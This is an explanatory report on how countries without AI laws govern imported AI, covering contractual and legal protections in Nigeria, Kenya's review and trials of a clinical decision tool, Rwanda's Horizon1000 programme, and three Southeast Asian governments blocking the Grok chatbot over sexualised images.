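# Regulatory lag in smaller jurisdictions and its effect on global AI safety floors

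## Governing imported AI without an AI law

Regulatory lag is the time between a technology's arrival in a jurisdiction and when somebody there can enforce rules for it. This lag tends to be long for artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the systems that the rest of the world uses, and a chatbot released in California can reach Lagos or Jakarta the same week. Legislation takes longer. The European Union adopted its Artificial Intelligence Act, the most comprehensive AI law so far, in May 2024. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, only six economies outside the EU have since enacted "horizontal" AI laws, which cover AI in every sector: Japan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Taiwan, Uzbekistan and Viet Nam.

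Nearly everywhere else, people use AI under rules that legislators wrote for other purposes. Most of these places are importing jurisdictions, meaning countries or territories whose people use AI systems from elsewhere and which host no frontier developer (a company whose models are at or near the highest capability of their time). These places raise two questions: what protects people there while the law catches up, and whether weak protection there makes AI less safe for everyone else.

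### From OpenAI to a shopkeeper in Lagos

Suppose a shopkeeper in Lagos uses ChatGPT, the American company OpenAI's chatbot, to draft letters to suppliers and occasionally to ask about a rash. Nigeria has no AI statute. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) records that the country's House of Representatives gave four consolidated AI bills a second reading in December 2024, and in August 2026 the World Bank still listed Nigeria among the countries debating a law. Even so, some rule applies at nearly every step between OpenAI and the shop.

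OpenAI's own policies apply before any government's. The company decides what its model refuses to do, and a refusal trained into the model works the same in Lagos as in Los Angeles unless the company chooses otherwise. For the shopkeeper, this is probably the most useful protection of all. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN AI Advisory Body, says that leading AI companies can reduce risks upstream and so often have more direct influence over later uses than most countries acting alone. But OpenAI can change its policies at any time, and nobody in Nigeria has a say in that. Christopher Olah, a cofounder of the rival developer Anthropic, has acknowledged that the incentives on AI companies can "sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". The World Bank quotes him in arguing that market forces alone will not make AI trustworthy.

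OpenAI also has to obey the law at home. The United States has no general federal AI statute, but California, where the company has its headquarters, enacted 13 AI bills in 2025 alone, including some on safety and transparency duties and the protection of children. Some California laws also benefit people abroad. For example, the state requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation on the sources and ownership of their training data, which anyone can read online. But rights that California grants only to its residents don't protect users in Lagos.

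OpenAI's contract with users also depends on where they live. Its *Europe Terms of Use* cover people who live in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and a separate document covers everyone else. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use*, a summary of the latter, describes an agreement with a Delaware company under California law, in which users accept binding individual arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days. A shopkeeper with a small complaint is unlikely to pursue it on those terms. It is uncertain whether a Nigerian court would hold a local consumer to them.

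A local business may stand between the developer and the user. If a Lagos pharmacy runs its website chatbot on OpenAI's model, OpenAI is the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the pharmacy is the deployer, which uses it in its own work. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* forbids business customers to bypass the service's protective measures or safety mitigations, so the pharmacy has a contractual safety duty that no Nigerian AI statute imposes. In return, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) promise to cover business customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, but this would be little help if the chatbot recommended the wrong cream. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), a customer in Lisbon deals with OpenAI Ireland Ltd., while a customer in Lagos deals with the American company, which a Nigerian regulator cannot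 easily act against.

Countries without an AI law often have other laws that can apply to imported AI. Almost all of the 121 economies in one World Bank database have a data-protection law, and 43 require organisations to tell people when they are subject to an automated decision. Regulators have used such laws against AI and related technology. In 2023, Senegal's data commission refused to let a company monitor its employees by facial recognition, and Kenya's data commissioner suspended Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises for digital identification. Consumer law can also apply to foreign platforms. In 2025, a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, for breaches of consumer, data-protection and privacy law.

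Governments can also order telecoms operators to block a service. The Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 under a 2012 cybercrime law. Criminal law applies to people who use AI to commit crimes, so someone who swindles pensioners with messages written by ChatGPT still commits fraud. If a pharmacy's chatbot starts to diagnose rashes, a health regulator may treat it as a medical device that needs approval. Singapore's regulator revised its guidelines on medical software in 2025 to cover machine learning, under a health-products act from 2007.

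These laws mostly do not require anyone to check an AI system before it causes harm. Fraud and consumer law apply once somebody has suffered a loss. Medical approval comes beforehand, but only for tools that count as medical devices, and a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks and that businesses can build into many products) does not obviously count as one because a user asks it about a rash. Data-protection law does not help if a chatbot gives bad advice without mishandling personal data. The World Bank adds that regulators struggle to audit opaque systems.

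Some governments prefer to build on existing law rather than start again. The Cayman Islands have 89,000 people and no dedicated AI regulator. Drawing on experience leading the AI part of the territory's digital strategy, Deasey-Weinstein argues in *When the framework doesn't fit* that setting one up would make no sense at that scale. The plan is to equip the financial regulator and the Ombudsman's office, which already handle risk rules and cross-border compliance, to deal with AI.

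### What makes a jurisdiction small

In AI regulation, a smaller jurisdiction is one with little bargaining power over the developers whose systems its people use. The Cayman Islands are small by any measure, but Nigeria also qualifies, despite having more than 200 million people. After the tribunal's ruling, Meta said it might leave Nigeria to avoid the risk of enforcement. It is hard to imagine the company saying the same to the European Union over a similar sum. Indonesia can qualify for the same reason.

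Population is a poor guide to a country's influence over AI developers, because what a developer would lose by leaving depends on how much people there spend. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about the EU's influence on rules elsewhere, Anu Bradford (2021) notes that few global companies can do without the European market. Asked whether China might gain similar influence, she replied that regulatory capacity is more closely tied to GDP per head than to total GDP. If that is true of China, Nigeria's large population should give it even less influence, because its GDP per head is much lower.

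A small jurisdiction with little bargaining power with OpenAI can still shorten its regulatory lag at home, at least for what its own clinics and banks do with AI. Deasey-Weinstein points out that in the Cayman Islands every relevant decision-maker fits in one room, and that the government can pilot, test and revise an approach within months.

### Three kinds of lag

Nigeria has no AI law, the simplest form of regulatory lag. Governments in this position can still act under general statutes, as the Meta case shows, but the presence of AI in a product does not itself create any legal obligations.

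A jurisdiction may instead have an AI law whose main duties do not yet apply, and the EU is the best example. Its AI Act puts the heaviest duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and medical care. In June 2026 the member states approved amendments that postponed those duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, about five years after ChatGPT's launch, and to August 2028 for systems inside products. The regulators were late as well. Deasey-Weinstein notes that only 8 of the 27 member states had designated their single points of contact, although the EU had allocated roughly €1 billion to implementing and enforcing the Act. Other parts of the Act, including some transparency duties, already apply.

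Regulatory lag is hardest to see from outside when a law exists but nobody enforces it. Italy's data-protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €20 million for unlawfully processing the personal data of people in Italy. The World Bank reports that the fine remains unenforced and that the company has yet to delete the data. Italy is a rich country with an experienced regulator backed by EU data law. Regulators in poorer countries complain more often of inadequate budgets, and the World Bank warns them against "isomorphic mimicry", copying another country's best practice without the capacity to enforce it.

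Each kind of regulatory lag needs a different remedy. A country with no AI law needs to draft one. A country whose law has not yet taken effect needs to appoint authorities and issue guidance, and industry may use the delay to get the law weakened. Where a law is in force but unenforced, more drafting does not help. A government that passes a statute it cannot enforce may appear to have closed the gap while the people the law was meant to protect are no better off.

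### Counting the countries left out

The most commonly cited figure for the scale of the problem is the UN AI Advisory Body's finding that 118 countries were parties to none of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN system. Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were parties to all seven initiatives. The 118 include 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

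The figure measures diplomatic participation. A country counted as a party if it had endorsed the relevant document, and most of the seven documents are statements of principle that cannot be enforced in court, such as the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. The United States is a party to all seven but has no general AI statute, while a country that is party to none could still have a data commissioner who rejects facial-recognition schemes. The Advisory Body also left out regional agreements, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions. It expected its analysis to be out of date within months, but UN News (2025) repeated the figure a year later, and the World Bank did so in August 2026.

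There is also disagreement about whether the figure should alarm anyone. *The good, the not so good, and the ugly*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings on a draft of the UN report, calls it natural that the G7 countries took the lead, since AI has advanced furthest there. The Advisory Body partly agrees, calling selectivity understandable at an early stage. Brookings has a point about who should go first, but that does not settle who should have a say later, when rules written by a few countries start to shape the products that everyone else imports.

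Comparitech's *AI legislation*, a survey by a consumer-review site, found early in 2026 that 33 of 178 countries were bound by comprehensive AI legislation, 27 of them through the EU, and that another 47 were working on it. That leaves 98 with neither. Comparitech's six non-EU countries differ from the World Bank's six because only Comparitech includes China and El Salvador, so the sources disagree about which countries have an AI law. Neither count covers enforcement.

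### Harms that stay and harms that travel

Someone in Toronto might reasonably ask why any of this should concern them. The answer depends on the kind of harm.

Some AI systems cause harm only in the country that uses them. The World Bank describes a 67-year-old widow who lost her legal entitlement to subsidised grain because a government AI system had mistaken her late husband, a street vendor, for a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and civil-society groups later found thousands of wrongful exclusions. The failure was grave, and the remedy lies with the government that bought and ran the system. Her country's lax rules did not harm people elsewhere, and she got no protection from strict rules in Canada.

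If a developer left the safeguards off its model in one country, a criminal there could use it to break into a hospital network on another continent. The hospital's government may have excellent AI rules, but the UN AI Advisory Body observes that national regulations end at physical borders, which limits what any one country can do about harm that starts elsewhere. Everyone's protection against such harm therefore depends on the jurisdiction where safeguards are weakest. Attackers elsewhere could also use that jurisdiction's version of the model if they disguised their location well enough.

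The safety floor of an AI system is the lowest level of protection it actually gives users and third parties in any jurisdiction where it is available. It depends on how the product behaves, whatever the law requires. If a model refuses to write malicious code for anyone, anywhere, people in Nigeria get the same protection on that point as people in the EU, although Nigeria has no AI law. If the developer had switched on the refusal only for European users, the floor would be whatever protection people in Lagos get, however strict the EU's rules. A low floor is unjust to the people who get the least protection, and when harms can cross borders, it also endangers everyone else.

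### Two predictions about the floor

Strict rules in one jurisdiction may raise the safety floor everywhere. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argues that the EU can spread its rules through the world economy without treaties or other governments' cooperation. In the de facto Brussels effect, companies apply EU rules worldwide because one version costs less than several. In the de jure Brussels effect, other governments enact laws modelled on EU law. Sometimes they do so because local exporters who already comply with EU rules lobby for it, and sometimes because they have few legal drafters and find the EU's detailed texts, available in many languages, the easiest to adapt. If the prediction holds for AI, a shopkeeper in Lagos would get something like European protection whether or not Nigeria's parliament passes an AI law.

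Bradford's theory sets five conditions. The regulating power needs a large market, capable institutions and the will to write strict rules. Its rules must target something that cannot move elsewhere, and companies must find it unattractive to make different versions for different places. Chatbots meet the fourth condition because OpenAI cannot move Europe's consumers, even if it moves an office. Bradford considers the fifth condition the most important, and it is the doubtful one for AI. OpenAI already offers Europeans different contracts from everyone else, so companies can easily vary a chatbot's legal terms by region. It is less clear whether they would also vary the safeguards inside the model.

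In *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, an analysis from before the Act passed, Brookings expected the Act's effect outside the EU to vary by product. Companies would probably tell all website visitors when they are talking to an AI, because the notice is easy to add. But developers of software that screens job applications build separate models for different openings and regions, so they might test the models used outside the EU less carefully where no regulator would check them.

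The pessimistic prediction is that the same differences between countries could lead to a race to the bottom. Companies may turn to regulatory arbitrage, which means placing an activity where the rules are lightest while serving people elsewhere. A deployment haven is a jurisdiction that a company chooses for releasing or running an AI system because its rules are weak. Governments may then compete for these companies by cutting safeguards. The World Bank warns that without an agreed international floor, developing countries may come under pressure to drop essential guardrails to attract foreign investment. A small state may also have its own reasons to offer light rules.

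*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If countries leave gaps between their rules, activity can move to the laxest jurisdiction. If each country writes its own demanding rules, developers face a patchwork of obligations and may leave smaller markets, which they can most easily do without. Meta has already threatened to leave Nigeria.

The two predictions could both be right about the same company, though people often present them as opposites. Bradford's point about movement suggests how. A developer that wants European customers must follow European rules for them wherever it is based, and may find it simplest to treat all its customers alike. It can still put its servers, its legal seat or an early trial of a risky product somewhere with looser rules. Another possibility, which gets little attention in either theory, is that nobody moves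 anywhere and the product is worse, or less well tested, in places where no one checks.

If users in a country with no AI law get the same safeguards as Europeans because of European rules, that is evidence for the Brussels effect. Evidence for regulatory arbitrage must show that a developer chose a location because its rules were weak. Weak rules in a country to which no developer has moved support neither prediction.

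## Approving a clinical AI tool in Kenya

Governments have more practice checking medical products before use than checking almost anything else, so a clinic is a good place to see how a country without an AI law handles an imported system. Kenya has an AI bill but has not enacted it. In February 2024 Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its clinicians AI Consult, a tool that sends their notes to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and returns advice on the patient.

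Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda wrote instructions for the model, which had not been specially trained for these clinicians. EasyClinic, the Indian company that provides the clinics' electronic records system, connected the records to OpenAI's service.

### Into the clinics first

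Officers had to click a button to get advice from the first version. Early on, Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and scored the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that 85 cases scored 4 or 5, 14 scored a neutral 3 and one had too few notes to judge. The team found nothing unsafe. Between July and September 2024, officers used the tool in 36,670 consultations, 47% of the total.

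*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and less reassuring review of those three months. A panel of Kenyan doctors read 1,469 of the consultations and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). The officer had followed that advice, fully or partly, in 67 of the 115. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm, and some verdicts were debatable, since one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 cases that the panel rated as major concerns. But Penda only advertised for these reviewers in January 2025. As far as either paper records, only Penda itself had tested and audited the tool when it spread through the clinics.

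The second version, launched that same month, runs automatically whenever the officer moves on from an important field in the record. The model reviews the notes and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow is a warning that the officer can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before going on, but the officer still makes every decision.

### Five approvals and no product review

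Penda gave this version to half of its officers and studied the results with OpenAI. Five official bodies approved or licensed the study. Korom and colleagues don't describe what each one examined, so the last two columns are largely inferred from each body's role.

| Body | What it gave the 2025 study | What it could check | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee of AMREF Health Africa, a health charity | Ethics approval | Risks to participants, consent, handling of patient data | Whether Penda should keep using the tool afterwards |
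| National Commission for Science, Technology and Innovation | A research licence | Whether the research could go ahead | Whether the tool was fit for routine care |
| Nairobi County | Approval | Research in the county's 15 Penda clinics | Anything at Penda's clinic in Kiambu County, which the study left out |
| Ministry of Health and Digital Health Agency | Approval and consultation | Fit with national priorities and data protection | Registration as a health product, which is another regulator's job |

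None of them could look inside GPT-4o, because OpenAI does not publish the model's weights or its training data.

The ethics committee also decided that patients did not need to consent to this study, because it used routine data without names and did not change the care they would get during the rollout anyway. That reasoning makes sense for a study that only reads records, but it assumes the tool will be in the consulting room, and a product regulator would first have asked whether it should be there.

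Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board regulates health technologies. Under Kenya Law's *The Pharmacy and Poisons (Registration of Health Products and Technologies) Rules* (2022), nobody may import, make or sell a health technology that the Board has not registered. Applicants must submit data on safety and performance and a copy of any foreign authorisation. Foreign companies must also appoint a representative in Kenya. Registered companies must report changes that could affect patients, and the Board can cancel a registration.

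AI Consult went through none of this. When researchers prepared a second study, a randomised trial, the Board determined that the product fell outside its oversight. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026), which reports the trial, mentions the ruling in a single sentence and gives no reason for it. The ruling isn't an obvious one, because South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA (2025), counts AI systems that recommend treatments to health professionals as medical devices, and that is a fair description of AI Consult.

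No foreign regulator seems to have assessed the tool either. Neither study mentions such an assessment, and nobody had an obvious reason to seek one, since Penda used AI Consult only in its own clinics. So the trial, like the earlier study, went ahead on ethics approval, county authorisation and a research licence.

### Better notes, similar outcomes

The 2025 study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April. Penda randomly assigned half of the officers in each clinic to use AI Consult, leaving 57 officers with it and 49 without. OpenAI selected 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, who rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from. During the main study period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This amounted to one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment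 error in every 14.

These numbers warrant caution because OpenAI paid for the study and several of the company's employees are authors. Two doctors rating the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The effect also depended on management. In the first month, when officers had the tool but little coaching, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were much smaller and not statistically significant.

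The biggest difficulty is that the raters saw only the notes, not the patients. AI Consult pushes officers to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond.

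The trial measured patient outcomes. Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 with AI Consult and 51 without, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know the group assignments phoned patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of six family doctors then decided whether treatment had failed. Failures included patients returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis.

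Treatment failed slightly more often with AI (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But the trial's main result, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, favoured the AI, since a ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the most likely reason is that the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The trial randomised officers, who work in different places and see different numbers of patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw an officer with AI and 585 saw one without. If patients at some clinics are sicker, a group with more of those patients will have more failures even if the tool has no effect.

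As an invented example, suppose the AI cuts treatment failures by a fifth at two clinics, from 3% to 2.4% at clinic A and from 1% to 0.8% at clinic B. Clinic A has 1,000 patients with AI and 400 without, while clinic B has 500 with and 1,000 without. The AI group then has 28 failures among 1,500 patients (1.9%), and the other group has 22 among 1,400 (1.6%), so the AI looks worse overall even though it helped at both clinics. The trial's statistical model allows for differences between clinics and between officers, so its estimate is a better guide than the raw rates.

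The result is still not evidence that the tool works. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with effects ranging from a large reduction in the odds of failure to a small increase. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and they conclude that any real benefit is probably modest. Their estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

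The expert panel did rate the AI group's notes better on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness, much as the 2025 study had found. But correct use of antibiotics was no more common in the AI group, and neither was treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. During the trial, 33 patients went to hospital or died, and reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this does not prove equal safety, since detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

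The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Since they had doubts about the advice in only 82, at least 634 of the unjustified choices came after advice they considered sound. Officers seem to have set aside good advice more often than they followed bad advice, although they did sometimes follow bad advice from the tool's first version.

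The review covered only cases in which the tool had raised an alarm, so it provides little evidence about what the tool misses. The 2025 study includes some missed cases. Staff reported one case in which an officer prescribed a medicine that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, and AI Consult failed to suggest a safer one.

### Relying on another regulator

When Kenya's regulator lacks the staff to assess a product, its standard approach is regulatory reliance, which means basing its decision on another regulator's assessment of the same product. For example, if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already examined a blood-glucose meter, the Kenyan regulator can read the FDA's decision, confirm that the imported meter is the same one, and skip most of its own review.

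In January 2026, the Board's staff listed three routes, called abridged, expedited and immediate recognition, in *Regulatory Updates- Kenya* (Ireri and Omondi, 2026). The reference authorities are the FDA, the EU's notified bodies (the private firms that certify medical devices there), the regulators of Australia, Canada and Japan, and the World Health Organization (WHO).

Relying on another regulator's approval can save a lot of time. Muchangi (2025), in *Kenya to rely on FDA for medical products approvals*, reports that the Board took about 341 days to fully review generic drugs in 2022, even those the WHO had already vetted. In a health agreement with the United States, Kenya committed to accepting FDA authorisation as sufficient by December 2026, subject to a check that the product is the same one the FDA authorised. The commitment covers drugs, diagnostics and other health innovations.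 It also serves American interests, because the US strategy behind the agreement aims to expand American companies' business in the countries it assists.

But Kenyan regulators had no foreign decision on AI Consult to rely on. OpenAI sells GPT-4o as a general model. Penda made it a clinical tool by writing instructions in Nairobi that told it to review a patient's notes, a step the FDA did not see. Much of the clinical AI in importing jurisdictions could follow this pattern, with a local company adapting a foreign model. The foreign regulator never sees the finished product, so the local regulator has no foreign review to rely on.

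Even if the FDA had cleared an American tool that also ran on GPT-4o, that tool would fail the check for sameness because its instructions, alert thresholds and patients would be different. The doctors who reviewed AI Consult's first version found that it had flagged a blood-oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. An American review could easily have missed that. If Kenya relied on FDA approvals, any class of advice software that the FDA decided not to review would also go unreviewed in Kenya.

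### After the study ends

Ethics approval covers a study only while it runs. During the trial, patients gave written consent and learned that AI might assist their clinician. Researchers had to report serious events within 48 hours, and an independent board could recommend stopping. These safeguards were part of the trial, and neither paper records any body approving AI Consult for routine use before, during or after the research.

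Penda itself still monitors the tool. Any employee can file a safety report, and managers can see every answer from the model. They also track the share of visits that officers finish with a red alert unresolved, which in the AI group fell from 35–40% to 20% after a coaching campaign. Penda has published its full instructions to the model and let outsiders run a trial that might have embarrassed it. No regulator requires any of this, and another clinic chain could install a similar tool and do none of it. In their review of the first version, Agweyu and colleagues say that without a legal requirement "it is unclear why developers and deployers would agree" to constant monitoring.

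This matters most when the model changes. Korom and colleagues say AI Consult was built so that Penda can easily switch models, and newer OpenAI models were already available when they published. The trial tested one release of GPT-4o, from May 2025. Agweyu and colleagues expect a newer model to give better advice. But it might also raise red alerts at different moments, and Penda had needed several rounds of adjustment to keep these alerts from overwhelming officers. After a change of model, the trial's results would no longer describe the tool in use, and Penda would not have to tell anyone.

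Kenya has started to close this gap. In April 2026 the Board issued a guideline on medical-device software. It covers AI that helps clinicians make decisions, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare*, so it would seem to apply to AI Consult. Press reports disagree on whether the guideline is final. The Star (2026) wrote in April that the Board had published it, but Ngugi wrote in May that the Board was still drafting it.

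According to *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026), developers would have to track software versions, monitor real-world performance and report to the Board every year. If a system keeps learning after release, they would also need a way to roll it back to an earlier version.

AI Consult would probably do well on clinical evidence, since it is one of the few tools of its kind to have been through a randomised trial. Other requirements look harder to meet. The Board wants AI trained on Kenyan data, and Penda did not train GPT-4o. Developers must also show that their training data is representative, which Penda cannot do because it has never seen GPT-4o's training data. A Board official told The Star that patient data must stay in Kenya and that developers must not share it with third parties, but AI Consult sends notes, with the names removed, to OpenAI. It is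 also unclear who would have to report an update, since EasyClinic supplies the records system, Penda the instructions and OpenAI the model. OpenAI is the most likely to make a change that matters, and it has the weakest ties to the Kenyan regulator.

If the Board applies these rules strictly, Penda might have to switch the tool off or rebuild it around a model it can run in Kenya. If the Board waives them for general-purpose models, the guideline will not cover the systems that prompted much of the concern. The Star reports that the Board is hiring technical staff to do the checking.

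### Horizon1000 in Rwanda

In Kenya a clinic chain chose the tool and then sought approvals, whereas Rwanda's arrangement began with international organisations. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI launched Horizon1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary-care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, starting with a pilot in Rwanda. Africanews (2026) reported that Rwanda would test the technology in more than 50 clinics. The country has one health worker per 1,000 people, a quarter of the recommended number.

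The programme has the same two backers as the research in Kenya. OpenAI funded the 2025 study, and the Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave the trial computing credits and technical advice but had no say in its design. The researchers submitted the trial's results to Nature Medicine in December 2025, a month before the launch, and the journal accepted them in June 2026. The announcement of 1,000 clinics therefore came several months before the public could read that the best trial of such a tool had found no clear benefit to patients.

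In allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026), Gates argues that bringing AI to Africa only after richer countries have benefited would deepen health inequality. His argument is strong where the alternative to an AI opinion is no second opinion, but weaker as a reason to skip product review. Review need not take years if a regulator has enough staff and a clear rule.

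Some of the obstacles are not regulatory. Health Policy Watch reported that at the launch Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund, a large funder of health programmes, pointed out that many African clinics have no internet connection and some have no electricity. In *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026), Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, said that AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. He was announcing at least $1 billion for AI tools over two years, twenty times Horizon1000's budget.

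A health ministry that runs most of a country's clinics can refuse a tool, or allow it only with local testing, more easily than a regulator can act against a product already in use. Rwanda is also better equipped than many countries to monitor such a tool. Its resources include a national health intelligence centre that draws on data from clinics and community health workers. But the ministry is also a partner in the programme, and officials who have promised a rollout by a certain date are in a poor position to stop it. An independent regulator would be a useful check on them.

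It is hard to tell whether one has had that role. allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (July 2026) still described Horizon1000 as a plan with a Rwandan pilot. It gave no count of clinics using the tools and mentioned no ethics or device review. Researchers are separately testing whether language models could help Rwanda's community health workers, in an observational study that uses recordings of real consultations in two districts. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) published the study's protocol, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, three months before the launch.

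## Three countries block the Grok chatbot

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each had to find a way to stop a harmful chatbot, Grok, that their citizens were already using, and none of them had an AI law.

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, a chatbot that also answers users of Musk's social network, X. In the summer of 2025, xAI added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). By the first days of 2026, Grok was altering photographs of real women at users' request to show them in bikinis or sexually explicit positions. Some of the images showed children.

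| 2026 | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | X and other governments |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Malaysia sends notices to X and xAI | |
| 5 January | | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain itself |
| 8 January | Malaysia sends more notices | |
| 9 January | | X limits Grok's image tool to paying users |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok | |
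| 12 January | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | | X announces further restrictions |
| 15 January | The Philippines announces a block | By now California's attorney general is investigating |
| 21 January | The Philippines says it will restore access; Malaysian officials meet X | |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block; the Philippines confirms that access is back | |
| 26 January | | The European Commission opens an investigation |
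| 1 February | Indonesia restores access on conditions | |

### Old laws, quick orders

Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs looked into Grok before blocking it and found no adequate safeguards against turning people's photographs into pornography, according to VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*. VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI* cites a 2020 ministerial regulation on private operators of electronic systems as the legal basis for the block. The regulation requires online services, including foreign ones, to register, and X had done so.

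Before blocking Grok, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, which regulates telecoms and online content, sent notices demanding safeguards against images that would break the law. It cited section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which covers obscene and offensive content (TechNode Global, 2026). X replied on 7 and 9 January. According to the state news agency, Bernama, the commission objected that the replies dealt mainly with users' reports of bad images and ignored the risks in the tool's design. The objection is strong, because a woman can report a picture only after somebody has made it and probably shared it. The commission ordered the block eight days after its first notices. The communications minister told Bernama (2026) that it covered Grok but not the rest of X.

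GMA Network reported that the Philippine telecoms regulator told internet providers to block Grok immediately, and that the government's cybercrime centre cited the Cybercrime Prevention Act. Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures* also lists a 2009 law against child pornography among the legal grounds. Most reports date the order to 16 January, a day after the announcement.

None of these laws mentions AI, and none of the agencies needed a court's permission first. Ang (2026), in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*, points to the two countries' strict rules on pornography. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, thinks religious conservatism explains less than it seems to, since other conservative societies did not act as aggressively against Grok. Experience with blocking better explains how quickly the three governments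 acted. All three had blocked pornography, gambling or illegal sales online before, so officials already had the legal powers and knew whom to call.

### What X and xAI promised

All three governments restored access after the company made promises. The best-documented promises are in a letter from X Corp to Indonesia's communications minister. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* lists stronger technical safeguards, limits on access to some features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for handling incidents. The list has no figures or deadlines that an outsider could check. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, called the letter a basis for evaluation and said the ministry would keep verifying the measures and could block Grok again if it found violations.

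xAI promised the Philippines more, at least at first. The cybercrime centre announced that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, which is unrelated to the Kenyan paper of the same name. Two days later the ministry described something narrower. Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in Phl after safety fixes* (2026) mentions tighter limits on prompts about real people and stronger enforcement of the usage rules. A cybercrime official said that the agency had checked the safeguards and was satisfied. Neither Daily Tribune nor ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026), which quotes the same official, describes the checks.

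Malaysia had said its block would stay until effective safeguards were in place. It lifted the block two days after meeting X, relying on the company's own confirmation. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that the commission promised continuous monitoring, but The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) notes that the commission did not say which measures X had taken.

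None of the three governments seems to have published results from its monitoring, and there are no reports that any has blocked Grok again. This could mean that the safeguards work or that officials have stopped monitoring.

Malaysia had also threatened to sue. On 13 January the commission said that it had appointed solicitors and would soon begin proceedings against X and xAI, arguing that the companies could be liable even though users had generated the images (The Star, *MCMC to take legal action against X over explicit AI photos*, 2026). No filing appears to have been reported since. X contacted the government (Marketing-Interactive, 2026) and the two sides met on 21 January, so the commission may have seen less reason to sue once it had the company's assurances.

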